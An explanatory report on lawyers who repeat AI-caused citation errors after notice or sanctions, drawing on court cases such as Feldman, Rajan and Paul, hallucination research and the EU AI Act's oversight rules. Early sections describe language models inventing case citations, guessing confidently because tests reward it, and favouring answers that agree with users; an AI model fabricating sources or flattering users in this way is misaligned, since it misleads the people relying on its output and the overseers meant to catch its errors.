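# Why people repeat AI-caused errors even after they have been caught and corrected

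## What is supposed to happen after an AI-caused error is caught?

An AI-caused error is a mistake in a person's work that came from an AI system's output and that the person failed to catch. An accountant may pass on a figure that a chatbot made up, or a doctor may sign a machine-written summary with the wrong dose in it. Courts have an unusually detailed record of such errors because judges publish written accounts of what happened. The record includes people who made the same kind of mistake again after being told about the first one. Such repetitions also matter outside the courts, because many plans for keeping AI systems under control depend on an overseer, a person who reviews, approves or corrects what an AI system produces or does. These plans largely assume that the overseer learns once an error comes to light.

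*Benjamin v. Costco Wholesale Corp.*, a civil case in a federal court in New York, is a typical example of a first error. *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the plaintiff's lawyer filed a reply brief with citations from ChatOn, a generative AI tool. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026), a law review article on court penalties for AI mistakes, counts five cited decisions that did not exist. Magistrate Judge Dunst ordered the lawyer to explain why she should not be penalized. The lawyer responded with copies of the real decisions from her opening brief and a signed declaration about the ones ChatOn had produced.

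### How an invented decision ends up in a brief

A court filing is a document that a party or its lawyer submits to a court, and a brief is a filing that argues a point. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. Each citation gives the names of the parties, the volume and page where the decision appears, the court, and the year. The judge and the other side rely on those decisions being real, because a relevant precedent can settle a dispute.

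A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns from huge amounts of text which word or piece of a word tends to come next, and writes by adding one likely piece at a time. Citations have a very regular form, so a model can follow "Smith v." with a plausible surname, volume number and court even if no matching decision exists. The model looks nothing up unless the system also searches a legal database. Rodriguez notes that even products built for lawyers can produce invented authorities. In one case where the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona suspected AI, it pointed to realistic names of non-existent cases next to actual courts and dates, which another court had listed as signs of AI use.

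AI models also invent references in academic writing. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test in which Walters and Wilder had two models write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%, often by joining a real author's name to a fictitious title. Both models are long out of date, but the problem persists. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a 2026 benchmark of 13 models with rates between 14% and 95%. Even researchers who know how the technology works evidently publish such references. The same paper cites Ansari's analysis of 100 bad references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, which found that about two thirds were complete fabrications.

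Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a model that guesses instead of leaving a blank to a student in a hard exam. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth nothing. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests therefore end up with models that guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. The first is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The second is that human raters, whose judgments shape later training, tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which is probably unhelpful to a lawyer who asks for a case supporting the client's side. However, there is also evidence that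 larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

A hallucinated citation is an AI-generated reference to a source that does not exist, or to a real source that does not say what is claimed. Both kinds look like valid citations and can only be told apart from them by verification, which means checking the AI system's output against a source that does not depend on that output. Asking the chatbot whether a case it cited is real does not count as verification.

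### Notice, the order to show cause and the sanction

Notice is the moment when someone tells a person that a specific piece of their work contains an AI-caused error. It can come from the opponent, as in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known case, where the lawyers did not admit the error for more than two months after the other side questioned their citations. It can also come from the judges, as in *Lichfield v. Kubler*, an appeal decided in July 2026, where counsel filed a correction only after the judges asked about the citations at oral argument. Bryan Garner, a well-known writer on legal style, recounts the *Lichfield* case in a 2026 column, *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught*.

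US federal trial courts usually handle AI-caused errors in filings under Rule 11, which makes whoever signs a filing responsible for a reasonable check of its law and facts. If the opponent seeks a penalty, the signer can avoid it by withdrawing or fixing the filing within 21 days. A judge can also act alone by issuing an order to show cause, which directs the signer to explain why the court should not impose a penalty. This route has no grace period and can be quick. In *Kaur v. Desso* (2025), where a lawyer had used AI to draft a submission with fabricated quotations, Judge Nardacci issued the order on 24 June, received the lawyer's answer on 27 June and imposed a sanction on 9 July.

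A sanction is a penalty a court imposes on a lawyer or party, such as a fine, an award of the other side's legal fees, a required course or the loss of the case. Judges also expect candour. According to Garner, the Ninth Circuit held in *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026) that a lawyer who replaces an invented citation with a real one does not correct the original false statement without disclosing that the first citation was invented.

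### How the error gets past the person

In research on people who work with machines, automation bias means giving an automated system's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. A lawyer shows this bias by keeping a citation because the chatbot's answer sounded confident, even after searching a legal database for the case and finding nothing. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works, as when a pharmacist stops reading the labels from a dispensing machine after seeing a thousand correct ones.

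The errors come in two forms. A commission error means acting on wrong automated advice, as when a driver follows the navigation system onto a closed road. An omission error means missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour that the software left unmarked. A lawyer who files a brief with a hallucinated citation makes a commission error. The same lawyer makes an omission error if the chatbot leaves out a decision that defeats the argument and the lawyer does not look for it. Court records probably contain far fewer omission errors, since nothing in the filing is false.

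### The assumption, step by step

"They'll learn from it" sounds like a single claim. It is at least five, and each depends on the ones before:

1. The person notices the correction. An order from a judge is hard to miss, but a footnote in an opponent's brief is not.
2. The person believes it, and doesn't conclude that the opponent searched the wrong database.
3. The person finds the right cause. "I used the wrong chatbot" and "I filed cases I had not read" lead to very different remedies.
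4. The person changes how they work, which means doing something different with the next brief and not only feeling bad about the last one.
5. The person keeps the change up under pressure, late at night before a deadline, months later, when the tool has been right fifty times in a row.

A break at any step is enough to produce a repeat error, a further AI-caused error of the same kind made after notice, the next time the system makes something up and nobody else catches it. Long chains are also weaker than they feel. If a person had a 90% chance of getting through each step, given success at the steps before, the chance of getting through all five would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. (The 90% is invented for the sake of the arithmetic; nobody has measured these steps in lawyers.)

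The third step is easy to underrate. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by the commentator Markus Brinsa, describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He had noticed the correction and seems to have believed it, but he removed only the quotation marks and left the inaccurate account of the cases. He treated the problem as one of punctuation, when his argument did not match the decisions.

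However, a lawyer with no second error on record has not necessarily learned from the first. The lawyer may have stopped using AI, or may have been lucky in what the tool produced or in who read the brief.

### Where law relies on the assumption

Rule 11(c)(4) comes close to stating the assumption that a penalty can deter repetition. It limits a sanction to "what suffices to deter repetition of the conduct" or to deter similar conduct by others in the same position. Deterring the person penalized is called specific deterrence, and deterring others who hear of the penalty is called general deterrence. The Supreme Court added this limit in 1993, when it also ended ten years of mandatory sanctions that critics had found too harsh. Judges must predict what penalty will be enough, which presupposes that the rule permits a sufficient penalty but doesn't guarantee that penalties work.

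Judges make that forecast when they sanction lawyers. *Gardner v. Combs* (2025), a court order that surveys earlier penalties, includes an Indiana case from May 2025 in which the court cut a proposed fine from $15,000 to $6,000 because the lawyer had since made efforts to educate himself. In effect, the court gave him credit for the later steps of the chain before he had been tested on them. In the same decision, as Rodriguez quotes it, the court observed that past sanctions "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent". A court can trust the lawyer in front of it and still doubt that sanctions will deter others. Law360's *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'* (2025) reported a September 2025 hearing at which a Connecticut judge had those other lawyers in mind, while the lawyer before her lamented that he had "trusted a tool".

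Garner makes the most direct case for specific deterrence. He writes that a lawyer who has paid a sanction is "unlikely to treat citation-checking as a dispensable step again". This is a reasonable guess, but he offers no data for it, and he notes that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers now check their citations. He compares the sanctions to speed cameras, which make drivers careful for as long as the cameras keep catching people. He also suspects that a habit formed on glaring errors, such as cases that don't exist, may not carry over to real cases cited for more than they held. Garner thinks the incentives have clearly changed, but he has doubts about the fourth and fifth steps.

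The European Union's AI Act relies on a related assumption, but applies it before any error occurs. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Makers must supply each system in a way that enables overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware that people may rely too much, or without thinking, on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 14 does not address overseers who have missed an error and then been told about it. It does require more than awareness for certain biometric identification systems, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

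None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to move that date to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The delay leaves time to revisit the awareness clause, which already has critics. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on the makers of AI systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

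Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally required organisations that make or use AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since 27 July 2026, they need only "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. National authorities were due to begin enforcement one week after the change, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. The European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers* explains that even the stricter version did not require employers to measure what their staff knew. An employer can therefore comply by running a course without checking whether it changes how anyone works.

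### Four things that people call "not learning"

Complaints that lawyers "never learn" run together four situations that call for different evidence.

**The same person can repeat an error within one case.** In a New York trademark case, Judge Failla's *Opinion and Order* describes a lawyer, Steven Feldman, who filed a brief full of false citations and then answered her order to show cause with a document that itself seemed to come from generative AI. She concluded that he "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes", as Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* reported. Being notified of the first error did not prevent the second, but a penalty may not yet have been tried, because a second error can come before any sanction.

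**The same person repeats after a sanction.** This directly tests Garner's remark and the first half of Rule 11(c)(4). Only a filing made after the sanction counts as a repeat. A lawyer who filed three bad briefs in one month, and was caught by three judges over the following year, may seem to have ignored two warnings but may not have received any before filing.

**The same organisation repeats an error.** The second lawyer in a firm to file an invented case may never have heard about the first incident. Garner notes that firms have long passed citation-checking down to junior lawyers and staff, so a partner who learns a lesson in court has to pass it on to whoever does the checking. If that doesn't happen, the repeated error may reflect the firm's procedures more than anyone's memory or character.

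Sometimes new people make a widely publicised mistake. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case, later than *Mata*, in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-invented authorities in a brief, and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. Either general deterrence failed or news of the earlier case did not reach these lawyers. The number of first-time offenders can rise even if every earlier offender has reformed.

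## What did lawyers who were caught more than once do the second time?

In a few cases, judges have recorded enough dates to show when a lawyer made an AI-caused error, was notified of it, and made another. The dates matter because only an error made after notice shows that the notice didn't work. These lawyers may be unusual, since judges probably write the most about their worst cases.

### Feldman: three filings in seven weeks

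Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, a defendant in a New York lawsuit brought by the toy company Flycatcher. On 20 June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims against his client. According to Judge Failla's opinion, at least 13 of the decisions the brief cited did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words he quoted.

Within two days, Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of every bad citation and asked him to withdraw the brief by five o'clock the next afternoon. Feldman answered that he had gathered some of the citations through Casetext, a legal research service. He had given up his subscription after Thomson Reuters bought Casetext and merged it into Westlaw, a major database of court decisions, so he said he was "unable to verify certain citations".

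Feldman wrote that he would replace the bad citations with other authorities, and he asked MacMull to "run" the new draft. MacMull took this as a request to check the citations, and declined. The next day Feldman falsely told MacMull that he had already informed the court. Two days later MacMull informed the court himself.

Within a day of the warning, Feldman had decided that the problem was access to a database and that a new set of citations would fix it. Neither conclusion required him to read the cases before filing.

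Judge Failla ordered Feldman to show cause by 10 July. He answered a day late, quoting *Fahrenheit 451* and invoking the scribes in the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal. He also argued that he had behaved better than the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, and supported this with a quotation he attributed to that decision. The quotation is not in the decision, and Failla found it through a Google search in a 2023 article about the case. Three days later Feldman filed a letter that opened with an ungrammatical sentence nine lines long, and the change of style made her more suspicious that AI had written the answer.

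In the answer, he also made his main promise, which was to set up "database reconciliation procedures" and consult legal archives directly. In her 18 July order, Failla remarked that most lawyers call this "conducting legal research" and told him that he must know how to confirm on Westlaw, without AI tools, that a case exists.

Three weeks later, with a hearing on sanctions two weeks away, Feldman filed a reply brief that the court had not asked for. It cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.*, a decision that does not exist. The brief gave two references for the case, but one led to a criminal appeal and the other to a dispute about pet shops. He had meant a 2021 decision by New York's highest court with Himmelstein in its name. He had cited that decision earlier in the lawsuit. The opposing brief had also cited it, on the same pages that his reply referred to.

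In a letter to the court (Law Office of Steven A. Feldman & Associates, 2025), Feldman blamed a "clerical error" during "a final verification of the citation string". He also complained about the pervasive use of "proprietary, non-neutral reporters such as Westlaw". That complaint is fair for decisions that only paid databases carry, but the *Himmelstein* decision he needed is in the ordinary published reports, and Feldman said he already had a copy.

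At the hearing on 22 August, he testified about how he checked his work. For a large case, when he had more time, he went to a bar association library with public access to Westlaw and Lexis, the other big database. For the June brief he "didn't have the time", so he found cases with Google and with vLex, a cheaper research service with some AI features. He then ran three automated reviews of the brief, first with vLex, then with a citation checker called Paxton AI, and finally with "AI to check again". He believed that the software had inserted false citations during those reviews and that he had mistaken them for corrections.

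He used NotebookLM, an AI tool that works from documents the user supplies, to review the content of his answer to the show-cause order. For the August brief, he listed his cases in a spreadsheet and downloaded them from the federal courts' records system. He already had *Himmelstein*, so he checked only its citation, not what the case said.

Failla believed very little of this. She accepted only that AI had hallucinated the citations in the June brief, and she concluded that AI had produced the later errors too. Feldman may have checked AI output with more AI, as he claimed, or hardly checked it at all, as her account implies. He admitted that he had not fully checked the June brief himself.

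On 5 February 2026 Failla entered default judgment against Feldman's client, Affable, so it lost without a ruling on whether the claims against it were sound. She later ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. He had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

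Both penalties came after all three filings, so the case is good evidence that a detailed warning, a judge's order and the threat of a sanction can all fail to change how a lawyer works. It doesn't show what effect an actual sanction would have had.

### Rajan: fined, sent on a course and fined again

Raja Rajan's case does test the effect of a sanction. In January 2025, while defending his brother and a company in a business dispute in Philadelphia, Rajan filed two motions that together cited two invented cases, one irrelevant real case, and two that later rulings had reversed or overruled. Judge Kai Scott of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania recounts Rajan's explanation in *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations, Inc.* (2025). Rajan said that a friend had suggested ChatGPT, which he had never used before, and that he let it write both motions. He did not look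 up the cases because he never in his "wildest dreams" thought it would make them up.

Rajan accepted that verification was the lawyer's responsibility. He also argued that a sanction would deter nothing, because he would no longer take part in the case. Judge Scott replied that she wanted to deter both him and other lawyers in future cases. On 27 February 2025 she imposed a $2,500 penalty and a one-hour course on AI and legal ethics.

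On 20 February 2026, a year to the day after the hearing on his first errors, Rajan filed a motion in the same case objecting to paying the other side's travel costs for a cancelled deposition. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer, for its article *A federal judge sanctioned a Cherry Hill attorney for filing a brief*, that he had written the motion with one chatbot and asked another to verify the citations. He could not remember whether he had used Claude, ChatGPT or Grok to write it. Opposing counsel found six false citations, five with errors and one to a case that did not exist.

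The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026), a post on a blog run mostly by law professors, gives a slightly different version. According to the post, Rajan used "an AI-assisted legal research tool" for the check. The false citations stayed in, whichever he used, although a tool that searches a real database ought to do better than a general chatbot.

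In 2025 Rajan did not check the chatbot's work at all. He noticed the correction, believed it, and learned that a chatbot can invent a case. In 2026 he had a second program check the first one's work, but he still did not read the court decisions himself.

The wording of the court's rules may have left room for this. Judge Scott's standing order requires anyone who uses generative AI for citations to disclose it and certify that every citation "has been verified as accurate". Rajan argued that the order did not clearly specify "human verification only". The judge treated this argument as an attempt to deflect blame, which it may have been, but it may also be an honest account of what he took verification to mean.

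Rajan said that he had rushed because he believed his time to object was about to run out. Scott wrote in *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations, Inc* (2026) that he could have asked for an extension, which the court would readily have granted. Rajan proposed a penalty of $950 because he had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions, mostly for other conduct. At the hearing he asked for whatever was "reasonable and fair to stop me from this nonsense".

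Judge Scott took the lawyer's series of violations as a sign that he needed more deterrence. This time she fined him $5,000, ordered him to take more courses and told him to supply proof of those he had already taken. If he misuses AI a third time, she will refer him to the state disciplinary board. Federal judges are increasingly ordering such courses, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026).

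Cleaner before-and-after comparisons are hard to find, because the lawyer, the judge, the lawsuit and the type of error all stayed the same. But the case involves only one lawyer, a fairly small fine and an hour of teaching. A suspension might or might not have worked better.

Rajan is probably not the only lawyer to repeat after a penalty. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* mentions two lawyers whose filings contained AI errors in three district courts, including the court hearing *Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation case against the founder of MyPillow. That court first fined them $3,000 each over a brief with nearly 30 defective citations. One of them had drafted the brief with AI and, he said, left the other to check the citations. The court later imposed $5,000 for repeated mis-citation.

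### Paul: 13 more filings after a notice he admitted receiving

James Martin Paul represented a maker of disinfectant sprayers and an associated businessman in eight related Florida lawsuits. He used AI in all eight. Judge Leibowitz, who presided over four of them, reconstructs the dates in *Byoplanet International, LLC v. Johansson* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025).

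The invented cases began in March 2025. On 25 April an opponent asked the court to throw out one of the suits, claiming that Paul's complaint cited no case correctly. Paul later agreed in court that he was on notice from that day, so the March and early April errors all count as first errors. The judge's timeline, which he calls non-exhaustive, lists 13 more filings with invented cases, quotations or references after the notice, the first on 5 May and the last on 10 June.

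The 5 May filing was Paul's response to the notice. He argued that courts do not dismiss claims over citation errors, and cited a case that does not exist. He added that Rule 11 sanctions require "bad faith, not clerical error", and attributed this to a real decision that does not discuss either. The 10 June filing answered an order to show cause and contained two more invented quotations about when courts may impose sanctions. Most of the filings in between were in other lawsuits, before other judges, and a warning in one case did not carry over to the next, although the same person signed the filings in both.

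Paul blamed one of these filings on time constraints. The judge called this "demonstrably false" because Paul had filed the response one day after the motion it answered and 13 days before it was due. A week later he filed another response 12 days early, again without using the time he had to check it.

A paralegal drafted the papers with ChatGPT, and Paul would "tweak" them. He relied on the paralegal for the case law, assumed it was right, and did no "due diligence" of his own. His method included no AI check, nor any other check that he could describe. He told the judge that he had last used AI in mid-May, but the timeline contradicts this.

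The judge dismissed the four federal suits in July 2025. The UIC Law Library reports a fee award of more than $85,000 and a disciplinary referral. By November, according to Law360's *Byoplanet International, LLC v. Knecht*, a Canadian lawyer and a former electronics executive were asking the court to make Paul pay $36,663 in fees, after he missed a 90-day deadline. As with Feldman, the penalties came too late to show whether a penalty would have stopped him.

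### Two lawyers who apologised and did it again within a week

In February 2026, Judge Walter Rice of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio issued an order in *Kettering Adventist Healthcare v. Collier* concerning two lawyers, Mary Scott and Leon Hewitt. Scott was a defendant and had also represented her co-defendant, Sandra Collier, before Hewitt took over.

On 15 September 2025, the opposing hospital network pointed out that at least three cases in Mary Scott's motion did not support the points she had cited them for. She cited the same three cases for the same points in her next brief. She later conceded that she had not stopped to "pause, reassess, and independently verify" before filing again. Hewitt then joined the case and signed a third paper, which Scott had drafted and he did not check before signing. The judge noted that he would have known about the problem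 if he had read the hospital's brief while catching up.

Judge Rice listed more than a dozen false citations in a decision on 2 January 2026 and ordered both lawyers to show cause. They replied contritely on 15 and 16 January. Mary Scott said she had used AI for "preliminary case identification", which she had thought it could do reliably, and accepted that the duty to verify was hers. Hewitt planned to bring in experienced litigators for independent review "where appropriate".

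On 21 January Hewitt and Mary Scott each submitted a statement to a second judge, who was about to mediate the dispute. Hewitt's statement cited two cases that did not exist as he cited them, three that had nothing to do with his points, and eight whose law he exaggerated or misapplied. Scott's had nine faulty citations. One was to *Kenty v. Transamerica*, which she cited for the same proposition as before, even though Judge Rice had singled it out 19 days earlier because it contained nothing like the language she quoted from it. The second judge cancelled the mediation.

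The order does not describe how the two lawyers wrote these statements, so some of the misstatements may have been their own rather than AI's. Judge Rice treated them as a continuation of the same AI misuse. For *Kenty*, the source hardly matters because she was repeating an error he had already explained to her.

The judge held both lawyers in contempt and fined Mary Scott $5,000 and Hewitt $2,500, a total of $100 for each of the 75 hours he had spent on the matter. He also referred both to the state's disciplinary office. Unlike Feldman's client, their client, Collier, was given some protection. The judge let her refile her motion with accurate citations, because rejecting it permanently would have punished her for her lawyers' conduct.

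### Shorter cases, and one that is not a repeat

In *Ader v. Ader*, a New York case from October 2025, defence lawyers filed a paper with hallucinated citations. The plaintiff flagged them and asked for sanctions, and the lawyers opposed the request with a brief that had even more hallucinated citations. The law firm Ropes & Gray summarises the case in a tracker of court rules on AI.

In *LeTennier*, an appeal in the New York State courts, the defendant's opening brief cited six non-existent cases, which the plaintiff identified as possible AI products. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* compares the case with Feldman's and reports that the lawyer kept using flawed research methods and did not check his citations. The case very likely counts as a repeat.

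In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce appeal from June 2025, the wife pointed out that the trial court's order relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have drafted that order for the judge to sign, which is common practice, although the appeals court made no finding about how the false cases got into it. Her brief on appeal answered the wife's complaint with 11 more citations that were either invented or irrelevant, including one supporting a request for legal fees. The appeals court fined her $2,500.

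*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, is harder to classify. The plaintiffs' side filed three briefs over five months with 15 fake cases and eight false quotations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). The defendants flagged the problem repeatedly, but UIC Law Library's account does not date the warnings, so we can't safely say how many of the fake cases came after the first one. The plaintiffs' lawyers clearly made their corrections after being warned, but they deleted fake cases and left in the claims that those cases had supported. The corrected version therefore had no false citations but still misstated the law.

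The court dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good and imposed a $15,500 sanction. It also ordered their lead lawyer to pay more than $80,000 in fees, and a local lawyer who had failed to take a meaningful part in the case to pay more than $14,000.

*Mid Central v. HoosierVac*, an Indiana case, does not count as a repeat because nothing indicates that the lawyer, Rafael Ramirez, cited non-existent cases again after being told of the error. It often appears in lists of repeat offenders because he filed three briefs with such cases, all in 2024. The sanctions opinion followed in February 2025. Reed Smith, a law firm, reports that Ramirez did not know at the time that generative AI invents cases, which suggests that nobody had yet told him about the first brief when he filed the third. His efforts to educate himself reduced the fine to $6,000.

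### What recurs

The table compares the five lawyers with the fullest records.

| Lawyer | Time to the next error | Penalty in between | Check on the next filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman | 19 days after MacMull's email | None | An AI tool, by his own account |
| Rajan | Almost a year after his fine | $2,500 and a course | A second AI tool |
| Paul | 10 days after the opponent's motion | None | A paralegal, he assumed |
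| Mary Scott | 19 days after the judge's decision, and once before it | None | None described |
| Hewitt | 19 days after the judge's decision | None | None described |

Most of these gaps are short. A lawyer is unlikely to forget a judge's list of their false citations in 19 days, so if forgetting played a part in any of these cases, it was probably Rajan's.

Lawyers often made the next error in the filing that was meant to address the last one. Feldman and Paul both put false quotations into their answers to show-cause orders, and the lawyers in *Ader* and *Shahid* did much the same in their replies to the accusation. The invented material was often about sanctions law, such as Paul's quotations on bad faith. This may be because an accused lawyer is under stress, suddenly needs authorities in an area they may not know well, and turns to the tool that produces them fastest. None of the judges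 tested this explanation.

Feldman, Rajan and Paul all blamed a lack of time, but the excuse was weak in each case. Rajan could have had an extension by asking for one, Paul filed almost two weeks early, and Failla told Feldman that if he could not verify a citation, he should not have used it. They may still have felt short of time, but they responded by keeping citations without opening the cited decisions.

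The person who signed each filing seems to have left the reading to something or someone else, even after the notice. The most striking example is using AI to check AI, but only Feldman and Rajan described doing this, and Failla did not believe much of Feldman's description. Hewitt relied on Mary Scott, and Paul relied on a paralegal, so a ban on AI checkers would have done nothing about Paul.

Several of them also corrected the text without changing how they produced it. Feldman offered replacement citations, and the lawyers in *Couvrette* deleted their faulty citations. Mary Scott did not replace or delete the three cases the hospital had flagged, or *Kenty*.

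Only Feldman said that he had no access to a legal database, and he knew of a library where he could have used both Westlaw and Lexis. His case is little evidence that lack of access explains the others, even though subscriptions are expensive and many of the lawyers in such cases work alone or in small practices. Rajan told the Inquirer that AI was an equalizer for solo practitioners, who cannot pay paralegals and junior lawyers to do their research, but he did not say that he was unable to look anything up.

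## How common is repetition, and what can the court record prove?

Steven Feldman, Rajan, Paul and about half a dozen other lawyers made another AI-caused error after someone had told them about the first. Whether they are unusual or typical depends on how many other lawyers got the same warning and then stopped. The closest thing to a list of lawyers caught making such errors is the AI Hallucination Cases database, which Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept since spring 2025.

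### What gets into the database

Charlotin started collecting cases because he was teaching the limits of language models and found hardly any data on hallucinations in court. He relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). His coverage is best for the United States, where court information is easier to get.

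Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference. He makes an exception for some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. He does not try to cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court. Errors that nobody spots are therefore missing, as are those that a lawyer quietly fixes before the judge writes anything.

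The record effectively begins with *Mata v. Avianca* on 22 June 2023, although four entries are slightly older, the earliest being a Brazilian election case from April 2023. In *Mata*, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side and the court challenged them, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written, with more bogus citations in them. The best-known first offence therefore already includes a repeat error, but the database lists it as a single case.

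Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from 2025. The total had reached 1,455 by 17 May 2026, and Robert gives a figure of 2,334 for 23 November 2026.

Robert reports that the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth up to late November. Some of that decline probably isn't real, because Charlotin often finds decisions long after judges issue them. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a count of 2,203 matters in October 2026, of which 1,264 were from 2026. The other 939 were from earlier years, over 200 more than the database held at the end of December 2025. The counts for the latest quarters will presumably rise in the same way, though perhaps not by enough to cancel the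 fall.

Other collections give different totals. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares three from early June 2026. Charlotin's collection had 1,058 US cases, while the legal database Lexis had put warning notices on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. *Handling Hallucinations* adds that all three include only people who were caught and whose court reported it.

### Who appears in it

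Most US entries involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 US entries. Of these, 885 (about 59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (about 39%) involved lawyers. The rest involved judges, expert witnesses and others. The self-represented share was about the same in 2025, at 308 of 524 US entries, according to *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026).

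Lawyers make up a smaller share of the recorded cases in Britain. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) describes a separate UK collection that reached 100 entries in October 2026. Self-represented litigants accounted for 64% of entries and lawyers for 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. That would also require knowing how many documents each group files and how many of those it writes with AI.

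Lawyers are a better test of repetition than the self-represented majority because they file briefs for a living. Someone who goes to court once in their life, over a divorce or a debt, can repeat the error only within that one lawsuit.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, looked up the lawyers and firms in 114 US cases from Charlotin's database, decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% had between two and 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Courts named the AI tool in just 34 cases, and in 18 of those it was some version of ChatGPT.

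The 90% figure does not prove that small practices are careless or lack the staff to check, though both may be true. Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so some of the 90% reflects how many lawyers work in them. Large firms may also catch more of their errors before filing, so they could use AI just as much and appear in the court record less often.

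### Why growth in cases says little about learning

People often read the rising total as proof that penalties don't work. Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings* quotes Freund, who publicly flags such cases, as saying that penalties have no deterrent effect: "The proof is that it continues to happen." Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* made a similar inference in April 2026, citing a day when Charlotin received ten cases from ten courts. Langham concludes that lawyers "have not heeded the warnings".

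These claims about general deterrence may be right, but they give almost no evidence of whether a lawyer who has paid a penalty learns from it.

Most of the lawyers behind the growth must be new. In Vaquill AI's count, US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Even if each of the 225 entries before 2026 involved a different lawyer, and each of those lawyers had exactly one more entry in 2026, at least 136 of the 2026 entries would involve new lawyers. The real number of newcomers is surely much higher, because it is very unlikely that every caught lawyer reoffends within months.

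Most of the people in the database have not paid a penalty, so their cases can't show how a penalty affects people. Langham reports monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 US entries for 2025 and in 58 of the 668 for 2026 up to late July, though the second figure will rise as judges finish pending cases. The other entries include warnings and orders to explain.

Far more legal work involves AI now than in 2023. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey from summer 2026 in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms over the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year before. If the number of AI-assisted briefs doubles and each one is a quarter less likely to be bad, the number of bad briefs still rises by half.

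The error rate for filings prepared with AI is unknown, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a maker of software for law firms, compares a little over 955 documented US cases with the roughly 40 million US cases filed since the start of 2023, which comes to about 0.002%. This is only a rough guide to the scale of the problem, because AI probably had no part in most of those 40 million lawsuits, and the 955 are only the cases somebody caught. Still, Charlotin himself told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases.

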